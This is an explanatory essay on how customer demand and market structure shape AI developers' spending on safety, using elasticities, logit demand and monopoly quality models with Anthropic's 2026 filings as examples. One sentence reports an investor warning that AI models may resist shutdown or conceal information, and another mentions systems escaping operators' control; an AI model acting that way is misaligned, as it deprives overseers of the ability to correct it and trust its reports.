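# Customer Demand for AI Safety and Developers' Investment under Monopoly and Competition

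## What AI buyers purchase and what safety means to them

AI developers earn money by selling access to their models. These are usually large language models, programs that answer questions, write text and code and, when run as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer. Models differ in price, ability and how often they fail in ways that hurt people. Reducing these failures costs money, and whether a profit-seeking developer spends it depends partly on how many customers would leave a less safe product or pay extra for a safer one. It also depends on whether customers can switch to a competitor. Economists have studied product quality for decades, and their work offers tools for analyzing both factors.

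Suppose a hospital and a student are each choosing between two models of about equal ability (the numbers are invented). The cheaper model costs four cents a use and makes two serious mistakes in every 10,000 uses. The safer one costs five cents a use and makes one. A hospital with a million uses a year would pay $10,000 more for the safer model and avoid about 100 serious mistakes. A student with a thousand uses a year would pay $10 more and avoid about one every ten years. Both would pay $100 per mistake avoided, but a serious mistake at the hospital may be a wrong dose, while the student's is more likely to be a wrong date in an essay. So the hospital buys the safer model, and the student reasonably buys the cheaper one.

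### Who the buyers are

The student and the hospital also buy different things. An individual subscriber pays a flat monthly fee for a finished app. Individual plans from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, cost $20 to $200 a month depending on how much use they allow, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. Many people pay nothing. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free and Go tiers of ChatGPT, which makes advertisers paying customers too. Anthropic sells no advertising, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), and relies on subscriptions and metered use.

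Companies mainly pay by use, for the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out, counted in tokens (typically fragments of a word). Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out; Fable 5.1, which it sells for long and demanding projects, costs $10 and $50. Buyers get raw capacity to build into their own products or operations, and larger customers also look for security controls and terms on how their data is handled. A company that buys this way is a deployer, as opposed to the developer that trained the model. The hospital is a deployer, and its patients never see what it pays for the model. A government agency that buys access is also a deployer, but the people it serves can seldom switch to another agency.

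Anthropic is the best-documented seller because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Sacra, 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from metered use and 21 per cent from subscriptions. About 11,900 customers, each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74 per cent of revenue over the twelve months to September, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the developer often reaches the final buyer through another large company.

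None of this applies to the industry as a whole. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4 per cent would use Claude. Two developers could sell the same model but have quite different reasons to make it safer if one sold mostly to students and the other mostly to hospitals.

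### Three things called safety

Buyers who ask whether a model is safe are usually worried about their own losses, such as those from wrong advice, leaked data, or an agent that deletes the files it was supposed to sort. Protection against these losses is a feature like speed or accuracy, and buyers who understand the risk have a reason to pay for it.

Developers also protect themselves from blame. A model may decline to discuss a medicine because an answer that led to harm would bring the developer a lawsuit or bad press. The risk to developers is real. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, according to Sacra's summary, that its models may resist shutdown or conceal information, and that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance. But a refusal that spares the developer some embarrassment can leave the buyer with a worse product, so this extra caution may lose customers.

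Safety also means protecting the public, for example from a cyberattack that someone carries out with the model's help or from a system that escapes its operators' control. The buyer gets only a small share of this benefit, as one member of the public.

A single measure can serve one of these purposes at the expense of another. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all inputs to and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, in case it needed to review them for safety. Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out this rule, which applied even to organisations whose agreements with Anthropic provided for no retention. Anthropic argued that it cannot detect some misuse without monitoring traffic. Some of that misuse involved stolen customer credentials, so the records also protected buyers. But storing patient data with a supplier also creates a risk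 for a hospital.

Customers evidently disliked the retention rule. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter, along with several unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI, so its separate effect can't be determined. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative, announced on September 1, that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. More than 100 customers, including some in healthcare and the public sector, helped develop it. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with no retention, which left Anthropic without their records. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the scheme entered public beta in late November. Engineering of this kind can reduce the conflict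 between customers' privacy and the developer's need for records, but it adds an expense that someone has to cover.

In debates about AI races, "safety" has a narrower meaning. People argue that competition makes developers cut corners on safety, and one objection is that buyers of cars and baby products often pay extra for safety, so manufacturers compete on it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has answered that "safety" in this context is best understood as whatever remains once everything that helps the product win is counted as performance. If buyers avoid agents that delete files, developers will work on the fault, and that work counts as performance. Monitoring that would catch a customer attacking strangers wins few sales, so most of it counts as safety. Competition then neglects safety almost by definition, and the open question is how much it neglects.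 This meaning is of little use for studying demand because it leaves out the safety that customers pay for. The level of safety, written *z* from here on, therefore covers a product's protection against harm whether or not buyers reward it.

### Price, margin and the number of sellers

Let *p* be the price of one unit of use, for instance a million tokens, and *q* the number of units a developer sells. Serving a unit costs the developer *c* for computing and everything else apart from safety. Each step up in safety adds *d* to the cost of every unit sold, so a unit at safety level *z* costs *c* + *dz* to serve. The margin is what remains of the price:

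margin = *p* − *c* − *dz*

With a price of $10, other costs of $6, and two steps of safety at 50 cents each, the margin is $3 per unit. The developer gains that $3 when a safer product brings in one more unit of sales, so every calculation of whether safety is profitable includes the margin.

A monopoly is a market with one seller, which sets its own price. Each price increase drives some buyers away, which limits what the seller can charge, but those buyers have no rival to go to. In perfect competition, the opposite extreme, so many sellers offer equivalent products that none can charge more than the going rate, and entry by new firms pushes that rate down towards cost. Most real markets lie in between. In an oligopoly, a few sellers each take account of what the others do. In monopolistic competition, many sellers offer products that differ enough for each to keep some customers after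 a small price rise.

Margins can be thin even when there are few sellers. Two firms with interchangeable products may undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more unit, which is known as Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the AI market was close to this at the time. People who compared answers blind could hardly tell the leading models apart, and the top-ranked model had only a 57 per cent chance of beating the fifth-ranked. Many observers believed that prices then barely covered running costs.

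It is hard to tell from outside whether that still holds. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, but Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers' requests, so the ratio is not a margin. The textbook cases assume a seller that maximises profit, whereas Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. How much this duty changes its decisions is a separate question, and the profit-seeking seller is still the natural place to start.

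### Safety costs paid once and on every use

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of an AI model into a large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of application, and a low variable cost for each use. Spending on safety divides similarly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and testing it before release cost the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a recent example, an automated system that looks for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. The company compared the system's results with those of outside participants in its reward programmes for finding such weaknesses. Once such a tool is built, its cost does not rise with the number of requests customers send.

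Monitoring has costs that grow with use, and *d* measures them. A second program that screens each exchange uses computing power every time, and the people who review suspicious cases have more to read as traffic grows.

The distinction matters because a one-off cost adds less to each unit as sales grow. A $50 million testing programme adds 50 cents a unit for a developer that sells 100 million units and one cent for a developer that sells five billion. A monitor that costs two cents a unit adds two cents for both. A large seller can therefore spend heavily on one-off safety measures with little effect on its price, provided it earns some margin to pay for them, while per-use safety raises the cost of serving every customer at any scale. Even one-off costs recur to some extent, since developers release new models every few months and have to repeat much of the testing.

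Part of the cost of safety is sales the developer gives up, which don't appear as spending. Fried reports that 5 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or terms of service. That is about $1.7 to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Not all of those violations endanger anyone. Some outside experts think that many consist of distillation, in which a customer queries a model on a huge scale to train another one on the answers. Still, a developer that enforces its rules strictly loses revenue, which may go to a rival.

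### The market in late 2026

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count roughly four companies at the leading edge of general-purpose AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind, and their developers include the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. Prices have dropped fast. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025, and its more capable successor cost $1.25 that August. Prices have kept falling since, and Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Yet its top model still sells for five times the price of its mid-range one, so buyers will pay a premium for ability they cannot get more cheaply. One model may also be better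 at code and another more pleasant to work with. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new versions appear.

Some antitrust scholars expect such a market to become a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. AI looks like a candidate because training is expensive and each further answer is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare $1 billion in training costs and perhaps $5 billion in running costs with more than $10 billion in revenue, which leaves room for several firms. Latecomers also catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and DeepSeek later trained a better model for about $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that the $5 million excludes the research behind the model, but they add that imitators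 need not repeat that research.

The cheap-follower argument is a weaker answer to a worry Korinek and Vipra raised earlier, that a developer whose models speed up its own research might pull away from everyone else. In 2024 this was mostly speculation. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If several developers reach that point together, one won't necessarily pull away from the others.

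The AI market currently falls between monopoly and perfect competition, though parts of it come close to each. A developer with the only model that can do a certain job is nearly a monopolist for that job until a rival or an open-weight model catches up. Independent hosting companies are close to perfect competition because they rent out the same downloaded models, so a buyer who dislikes one host's price can get an identical model from another. An AI developer's incentives vary between those of a monopolist and those of a perfectly competitive firm.

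## What the safety elasticity of demand measures

A developer deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know how many more sales a safer product would bring. Economists express such responses as elasticities. The safety elasticity of demand, *e_z*, is the percentage change in a seller's sales when the safety of its product rises by one per cent and its price stays the same:

*e_z* = (d*q*/d*z*) × (*z*/*q*)

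Here d*q*/d*z* is the number of extra units sold per unit of extra safety, for a small change in safety. (This d marks a small change and is unrelated to the cost *d*.) Multiplying by *z*/*q* converts this to the percentage change in units sold per one percent change in safety. *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?* (Gaynor, 2006) uses the same formula for the quality of care.

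Suppose a developer sells 100 million units a year at $10 each, and its model fails seriously once in every 500 tasks (the numbers are invented). The developer improves this to once in every 550 tasks and keeps the price the same, and sales rise to 103 million units. Safety has risen by 10 per cent and sales by 3 per cent, so *e_z* is 0.3. Revenue grows from $1 billion to $1.03 billion. Demand is elastic when the elasticity is above one and inelastic when it is below one, but people also use the words loosely for strong and weak responses, so it helps to give the number.

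The elasticity depends on how long buyers have had to react. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can use hundreds of models, and found that use of a new model jumped and then steadied within a few weeks. A hospital with a one-year contract can't switch that quickly, so its response over a month may be zero even if it leaves when the contract ends.

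### Putting safety on a scale

Safety has no natural unit, unlike price, which is measured in dollars. One possible measure is the failure rate. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes that accidents grow in proportion to the number of tokens a company runs through a model, so each model has a constant number of accidents per million tokens. In practice, the rate also depends on the task. A model may be reliable when writing essays but unreliable when calculating drug doses, where mistakes matter more. A usable scale therefore needs a fixed set of tasks and a weight for each kind of failure.

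The elasticity depends heavily on the scale used to measure safety, so it means little unless the scale is also given. Suppose a developer cuts serious failures from two per thousand tasks to one, and sales rise by 5 per cent. If *z* is the number of tasks per failure, safety has doubled from 500 to 1,000, and *e_z* is 0.05. If *z* is the share of tasks completed without a failure, safety has risen from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent, an increase of about a tenth of one per cent, and *e_z* is about 50, even though buyers have responded in the same way.

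Tasks per failure is the more convenient scale because a one per cent rise in *z* then means roughly a one per cent fall in the failure rate. Percentage changes are the same whether tasks are counted singly or in hundreds.

The scale also affects costs. A unit cost of *c* + *dz* assumes that every step up in safety costs the same, but safety that comes from training data may get more expensive as it improves. In Tsoy's model, the accident costs that more training could remove fall in proportion to 1/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of safety data and β describes how easily the AI model learns. If β is one half, each halving of those costs takes four times as much data. The straight-line cost is therefore best seen as an approximation for small changes in safety.

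### Price, willingness to pay and stated concern

The price elasticity of demand, *e_p*, is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one per cent and safety stays the same. A seller can face a low price elasticity and a high safety elasticity. For example, a hospital may accept a small price rise but stop buying after a run of wrong doses.

Estimates of the price elasticity show how hard it is to isolate one cause of buyers' choices. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides much of the response to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined open-weight models, whose prices vary between hosting companies. It estimated an elasticity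 of 0.55 across hosts of different models and 1.08 across hosts of the same model. Allowing for lasting differences between hosts raised the second estimate to 1.11. Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's own software, which takes price into account when choosing a host. A raw comparison of safer and less safe models would have the same weakness as the first study, since the safer models may also be more capable.

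Willingness to pay is an amount of money: how much more a buyer would give for one more step of safety. The elasticity depends on the marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the product became slightly dearer or slightly worse. If a step of safety is worth *w* dollars per unit to marginal buyers, adding it affects sales in the same way as cutting the price by *w*. This gives

*e_z* = (*wz*/*p*) × *e_p*

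If a step is 100 more tasks per failure, the developer with 100 million units starts at *z* = 5. If its marginal buyers would pay 40 cents more for a step, a 10 per cent improvement, which is half a step, is worth 20 cents to them, or 2 per cent of the $10 price. With an *e_p* of 1.5, sales rise by 3 per cent, as before. A hospital that would pay $5 for the same step, but would buy the model anyway, adds nothing to the elasticity. Two developers whose marginal buyers value safety equally can have different safety elasticities if one developer's buyers are more willing to leave.

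Stated concern is further removed from sales. A customer who is very worried about AI may still have no reason to change supplier, for example because all the suppliers seem equally risky. A survey question is more useful when it describes a specific change and asks what the customer would do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) did this for price, asking 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25 per cent increase. In response, 43.5 per cent said they would keep their plan, 21.7 per cent would downgrade, 20.3 per cent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 per cent would stop using AI tools. Counting only those who would switch or stop, the price elasticity is about 1.4. Those two groups contained only 14 and 10 people, though, and people don't always do what they say they will. A similar question about safety would have to specify a change in the failure rate.

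### From actual safety to perceived safety to sales

Buyers act on what they believe about a model. The response to actual safety is therefore the product of two elasticities, one for how far beliefs follow the facts and one for how far purchases follow beliefs:

*e_z* = (% change in perceived safety per 1% change in actual safety) × (% change in sales per 1% change in perceived safety)

Suppose a developer makes its model 10 per cent safer, but buyers notice little of the change and raise their estimate of its safety by only one per cent. The elasticity of belief is then 0.1. If sales respond to perceived safety with an elasticity of 1.5, they rise by 1.5 per cent, and *e_z* is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The developer gains little from the improvement, even though these buyers care a good deal about safety.

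Another developer might also have an *e_z* of 0.15, but with buyers who are well informed and care little about safety (0.75 × 0.2). If buyers' beliefs came to follow the facts fully, the elasticity would rise to 1.5 for the developer with uninformed buyers but only to 0.2 for the one with well-informed buyers.

The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. A researcher who tells people each model's failure rate and then records which model they choose measures only their response to perceived safety. That result will overstate *e_z* in a market where buyers rarely learn the failure rates.

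### New buyers and buyers who switch

Extra sales can come from people who would otherwise not have used AI, or from a rival's customers. The first is the market response and the second is the switching response. If 1 million of the 3 million extra units in the example come from new users and 2 million from rivals, the market response is 0.1 and the switching response is 0.2, which add up to the total of 0.3. A monopolist has no rivals, so it faces only the market response.

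Gaynor splits the elasticity slightly differently, writing a seller's sales as its market share times the size of the market. For small changes, the percentage change in a product of two numbers is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in each, so the seller's quality elasticity is the elasticity of its share plus the elasticity of the market. If the whole market was 500 million units, the 1 million new units enlarge it by 0.2 per cent, while the developer's share rises from 20 per cent to about 20.6. The market part is then 0.02 and the share part 0.28. The total is the same as before, and a monopolist again has only the market part, but the parts from the two methods should not be mixed.

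Both methods hold rivals' safety constant. If rivals make the same improvement, most of the switching disappears, and the response is mainly the growth of the whole market. For similar reasons, price elasticities are larger for an individual model or host than for all of them together, as Demirer and colleagues point out.

Releases of new models show how much the two responses can vary, although these models differed in much more than safety. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin saw use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall on OpenRouter, while use of the other models he examined did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users quickly with no visible loss to comparable models, so it seemed to enlarge the market. Fradkin cautions that this reading assumes the release did not draw people to OpenRouter from other AI services, since they would look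 like new users.

The Sonnet case also shows why *e_z* has to refer to the seller's total sales. If customers just switch from an old model to a safer one from the same company, sales of the safer model rise sharply, but the company's total sales may not increase.

### The logit model and a competition index

The logit model, a standard way to describe choices among competing products, links the switching response to market share. Train (2012), in *Logit*, traces its formula to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Each buyer gives every seller a score made up of *a* × *z*, a term *k* for everything else about the product, including price, and a random element of personal taste. The buyer picks the highest score. With the usual assumption about how tastes vary, the market share of seller *j* is

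*s_j* = exp(*az_j* + *k_j*) / (the sum of the same expression over all sellers)

The number *a* describes how much buyers care about a unit of safety. Raising *z_j* slightly increases the share at the rate *as*(1 − *s*). Dividing by *s* gives the proportional gain in sales per unit of safety:

proportional gain = *a*(1 − *s*)

The factor 1 − *s* is the share of the market the seller has not won. With *a* = 2, a seller with 90 per cent of the market gains at a rate of 0.2 per unit of safety, and a seller with 10 per cent gains at 1.8. Multiplying either rate by the seller's safety level, *z*, gives *e_z*.

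The gains are equal in absolute terms. In a market of 500 million units, a rise of 0.01 in *z* brings either seller 900,000 more units, which is 0.2 per cent of the large seller's 450 million and 1.8 per cent of the small seller's 50 million. But the large seller would have to pay for any per-use safeguard on nine times as many existing sales.

*Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population* (Colla, Bynum and colleagues, 2016) used this reasoning to measure how much competition a hospital faces. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals fixed prices, so they can compete for its patients only on quality. The paper adapted the logit competition index, or LOCI, which *A Competition Index for Differentiated Products Oligopoly with an Application to Hospitals* (Akosa Antwi, Gaynor and Vogt, 2006) had developed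 to study hospital prices in California. For each postal district, the index takes the share of patients who go to other hospitals. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to the districts that supply more of the hospital's own patients. The index runs from 0 for a monopoly to 1 for perfect competition. Large hospitals in rural areas tended to score between 0.2 and 0.3, and large ones in New York City between 0.76 and 0.91.

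In this model, a hospital's proportional gain in patients per unit of quality is *a* times the index. Colla and colleagues call this product an elasticity, but *e_z* as defined here is that product multiplied by *z*.

For AI, groups of customers could take the place of postal districts. Suppose a developer sells 40 million units to hospitals, which is 80 per cent of what hospitals buy, and 40 million to students, which is 10 per cent of what students buy. Half its sales are in a group where rivals have 20 per cent of the business and half are in a group where rivals have 90 per cent, so its index is 0.55. Its share of the two groups combined is only 18 per cent, and an index based on that share would be 0.82, making its position look much less secure than it is. The choice of grouping matters in practice because Demirer and colleagues found that AI use on OpenRouter was more concentrated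 within individual categories, such as translation or programming, than across the whole marketplace.

The more familiar Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds the squares of all the sellers' market shares. In a market split 90 to 10, it is 0.82 for both sellers, while LOCI is 0.1 for the large seller and 0.9 for the small one. LOCI better reflects how much each could grow by improving its product.

Colla and colleagues assume that the total number of patients from each district is fixed, so the index measures switching but not the market response, which is why it is zero for a monopolist. The assumption suits heart attacks better than AI. In a market of fixed size, a seller that loses share must also lose sales. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which developers do not release for download, had about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's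 traffic in mid-2025. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23 per cent, yet their use had continued to rise.

One remedy is to include "no AI" among the options. If a monopolist serves 60 per cent of all potential buyers and *a* is 2, its proportional gain is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per unit of safety, all of it market response. A nested logit model also groups similar options, so that how readily buyers switch can differ within and between groups. Elasticities in such a model are also sums of separate parts, according to NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling*.

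The logit results are not evidence about buyers. Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models*, show that when a seller has a small share, the formula almost entirely determines its price elasticity and makes it nearly proportional to price. They add that their results can apply to other product characteristics. In the standard model, a small seller whose product is twice as safe as another's would have about twice the safety elasticity, whoever its customers were. The researchers also tested more flexible versions, in which *a* can differ between buyers, but these did not reproduce the responses measured in an experiment that set toothpaste prices at random in more than 4,000 shops. The figures of 0.2 and 1.8 also depend on the assumption that both sellers' potential customers care equally about safety. A small developer whose users chose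 it for its writing style might gain very little from improving safety.

### Where a single number misleads

Some buyers apply a pass-or-fail rule. Suppose a group of hospitals will consider only models that complete at least 1,000 tasks per serious failure, and would buy 20 million units from a developer that now sells 100 million elsewhere. The developer wins none of this business by improving its model from 500 tasks per failure to 900, but wins all of it by going from 900 to 1,000, when an 11 per cent rise in safety raises sales by 20 per cent. Improvements beyond 1,000 win nothing more. The elasticity is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined because sales jump. Measured over the whole range from 500 to 1,000 it is 0.2, but a developer that used this average to plan a small improvement would be wrong at almost every starting point. Knowing the threshold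 and how much business depends on it would be more useful.

When many buyers have different thresholds, total demand can still respond smoothly to safety, since each small improvement satisfies a few more of them. Thresholds may also change. Tsoy describes a model by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which a new developer can enter the market only if its product is safe enough compared with the others, so it could fall short because its rivals improved.

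Buyers may also dislike a safeguard. If a monitoring system makes a model 10 per cent safer but its delays and false alarms reduce sales by 2 per cent, *e_z* is −0.2. Anthropic's rule on keeping customers' data may have had such an effect, though nobody has isolated it. Often these customers dislike the delays rather than safety itself, but a developer that cannot provide the protection without the delays still loses the sales. The elasticity therefore depends on how the developer improves safety, and two safeguards that prevent the same number of failures can have elasticities of opposite sign. Tsoy's model rules out the negative case by assuming that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful.

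Safety and reliability often improve together. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files less often is both safer and better at its job. If sales rise after such an improvement, how much of the rise is due to safety and how much to reliability cannot be determined from sales figures alone. Separating the two effects would require products that differ in only one of these qualities, such as the same model with and without a filter against misuse, offered to similar customers at the same price. A developer considering the combined improvement does not need to separate them, because it earns the extra sales either way. But the combined effect on sales is a poor predictor of whether the developer would pay for a safeguard that does not improve reliability.

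## How a monopolist chooses safety

A developer that is the only seller of AI models can win more sales by cutting its price or making its model safer. Either step reduces what it earns on the sales it already has. The most profitable level of safety therefore depends on how buyers respond to both price and safety.

### The Dorfman–Steiner condition

The developer's profit is its margin on each unit times the number of units, less its one-off costs *F*, such as training:

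profit = *q*(*p*, *z*) × (*p* − *c* − *dz*) − *F*

Writing *q*(*p*, *z*) shows that sales depend on both price and safety. A small price rise earns a little more on every unit but loses the margin on units that buyers no longer want. At the most profitable price these effects balance, which gives

(*p* − *c* − *dz*)/*p* = 1/*e_p*

The left side, the margin as a share of the price, is called the Lerner index. If *e_p* is 2, the margin is half the price.

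A small safety improvement brings in extra sales, each of which earns the margin, but it also adds to the cost of every unit. At the most profitable level of safety

(*p* − *c* − *dz*) × (d*q*/d*z*) = *d* × *q*

where the *d* on the right is the unit cost of a step of safety. Multiplying both sides by *z*/(*pq*) turns the left side into the Lerner index times *e_z* and the right side into *dz*/*p*. Since the Lerner index equals 1/*e_p*,

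*dz*/*p* = *e_z*/*e_p*

So the share of revenue that the monopolist spends on safety equals the safety elasticity divided by the price elasticity. Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner published the condition in 1954 in a paper that was nominally about advertising, and Gaynor applies it to the quality of health care. (One intermediate line in Gaynor's derivation leaves the costs out of the margin, but the final condition is correct.)

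As in the previous section, if marginal buyers would pay *w* for one more step of safety, then *e_z* = (*wz*/*p*) × *e_p*. Substituting this into the condition gives *d* = *w*, so the monopolist adds safety until a further step costs as much as the marginal buyer would pay for it. If a step costs 20 cents a unit and marginal buyers would pay 30, the developer can add it, raise the price by 30 cents, keep the same number of customers and earn 10 cents more on each unit. Gaudin (2022), in *Quality and Imperfect Competition*, obtains the same equality for a monopolist without assuming any particular shape of demand.

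If one-off safety costs rise in proportion to *z*, the monopolist again spends a share *e_z*/*e_p* of its revenue on them. With a ratio of 0.1, a developer with $1 billion in revenue spends $100 million, and one with $10 billion spends $1 billion.

### Two monopolists with different buyers

In an invented example, two monopolists sell in separate markets. Each has costs of $4 a unit before safety and faces a price elasticity of 2. Each step of safety adds 100 tasks per serious failure and costs 20 cents a unit. The monopolists differ only in their safety elasticity, which is 0.2 for one and 0.02 for the other. All these elasticities stay the same at every price and level of safety.

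Half of each monopolist's price is margin, and the other half covers safety and *c*. The monopolist with the more responsive buyers spends 0.2/2, or 10 per cent, of its revenue on safety. This leaves 40 per cent of the price to cover *c*, so the price is *c*/0.4, or 2.5*c*. The other monopolist spends 1 per cent on safety, which leaves 49 per cent, so its price is about 2.04*c*.

| | *e_z* = 0.2 | *e_z* = 0.02 |
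|---|---|---|
| Safety as a share of revenue | 10% | 1% |
| Price | $10.00 (2.5*c*) | $8.16 (2.04*c*) |
| Safety spending per unit | $1.00 (0.25*c*) | $0.08 (0.02*c*) |
| Margin per unit | $5.00 | $4.08 |
| Tasks per serious failure | 500 | 41 |

The second monopolist's model fails about twelve times as often. That failure rate maximizes its profit whether its buyers don't care about failures or can't see them.

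Constant elasticities can hold only over a limited range. With a price elasticity of 2 and a safety elasticity of 1 or more, profit would keep rising indefinitely as the model became safer. In practice, buyers would eventually stop responding to added safety, or further safety would become more expensive.

Spending on safety also rises when the price elasticity falls, because each extra sale then earns a larger margin. But captive customers don't necessarily give a monopolist a strong reason to make its product safe, because customers who won't leave over the price probably won't leave over safety either. If both elasticities halve, the share of revenue that goes to safety stays the same.

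### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

Committed customers have little influence on the monopolist's choice, since they would buy the model anyway. The economist Michael Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced a market failure to this. Prices do not convey how much such customers value quality, yet they benefit from it too. The social optimum, meaning the choice that gives the seller and all its buyers the largest total gain, depends on what a step of safety is worth to the average buyer. (Harm to outsiders is a further matter.)

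Gaynor gives an example in which the price that sells *q* units is

*p* = *z*(*t* − *q*)

The keenest buyer would pay *t* for each step of safety, the next slightly less, and so on down to nothing. Serving a buyer costs nothing, but reaching safety level *z* has a one-off cost of *kz*². The monopolist's revenue is *zq*(*t* − *q*), which is largest when it sells to half the potential buyers, *q* = *t*/2. Its profit is then *zt*²/4 − *kz*², and the best level of safety is

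*z* = *t*²/8*k*

At the social optimum everyone has the model, because serving one more person is free. The total value to buyers is then *zt*²/2. Subtracting *kz*² and choosing the best *z* gives

*z* = *t*²/4*k*

The socially optimal level of safety is twice the monopolist's. Suppose there are 8 million potential buyers, the keenest of whom would pay $8 per step of safety, and *k* is $1 million. The monopolist then provides 8 steps and sells to 4 million people at $32 each, while the social optimum is 16 steps for all 8 million.

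Half of this gap arises because the monopolist considers how much the marginal buyer values a step, which is $4, rather than the average customer's $6. Using the average for all 4 million customers would justify 12 steps. The rest of the gap arises because the monopolist has priced out the other 4 million potential customers, and a one-off cost is easier to justify when more people benefit from it.

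The monopolist can also supply too much safety. Gaudin explains that, for a given number of units sold, this happens when marginal buyers value safety more than the average buyer does. Suppose 80 per cent of a developer's customers are programmers who find its model indispensable and would pay 10 cents a unit for another step of safety. The other 20 per cent are newcomers who are on the point of leaving and would pay $1. If the step costs 50 cents a unit, the developer can add it and charge everyone $1 more without losing any customers. But the step is worth only 28 cents to the average customer, which is less than it costs.

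Either pattern could occur in AI. People who avoid AI because they distrust it are marginal buyers who care a lot about safety, and a monopolist would work hard to win them over. If the marginal buyers are instead students who want help with essays, hospitals that already depend on the model will get less safety than they would be willing to pay for. To correct the monopolist's choice, a regulator would have to know how much the average customer values safety. Spence calls this a difficult informational question, and the regulator can't learn the answer from sales figures.

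The problem disappears if the monopolist can charge each customer what the product is worth to them, because it then collects the full value of any improvement. Gaynor points out that customers are no better off, because the seller takes all the gain. A developer that negotiates separately with its largest customers comes closer to this kind of pricing than one that sells a $20 subscription to millions.

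### Selling less safe versions

So far the monopolist has sold a single version, which can make it unprofitable to serve buyers who want more safety. The monopolist with a $10 price and 500 tasks per failure earns $500 million before one-off costs if it sells 100 million units. Suppose again that a group of hospitals would buy another 20 million units if the model reached 1,000 tasks per failure. This improvement would add $1 to the cost of every unit, so at the same price the developer would earn only $480 million on 120 million units. But if the hospitals would pay $12 for a separate, safer version, the developer could keep selling the original unchanged and earn an extra $120 million.

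*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyses a monopolist that sells several versions of a product but cannot tell in advance which buyers value quality most. The monopolist has to design and price the versions so that each buyer chooses the one meant for them. If the cheap version is too good, customers who would otherwise buy the expensive one may choose it instead.

Suppose equal numbers of clinics and students each want one subscription. A clinic would pay $6 for each step of safety and a student $4. A version with *z* steps costs *z*²/2 dollars to supply, so each step costs more than the last. Under perfect competition, where prices equal costs, students would choose 4 steps and clinics 6.

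| | Competition | Monopoly, students keep 4 steps | Monopoly, most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' version | 4 steps at $8 | 4 steps at $16 | 2 steps at $8 |
| Clinics' version | 6 steps at $18 | 6 steps at $28 | 6 steps at $32 |
| Profit per student and clinic | $0 | $18 | $20 |

If the monopolist offers students 4 steps for $16, it can charge clinics no more than $28, because above that they would buy the students' version. Removing one step from the students' version reduces profit by 50 cents per student, but it makes that version less attractive to clinics, which will then pay $2 more for their own. Removing a second step costs $1.50 per student and again gains $2 per clinic. Removing a third would cost $2.50 per student, more than the $2 gained per clinic, so the monopolist offers students 2 steps. Students pay the same price as they would under competition but get half as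 much safety.

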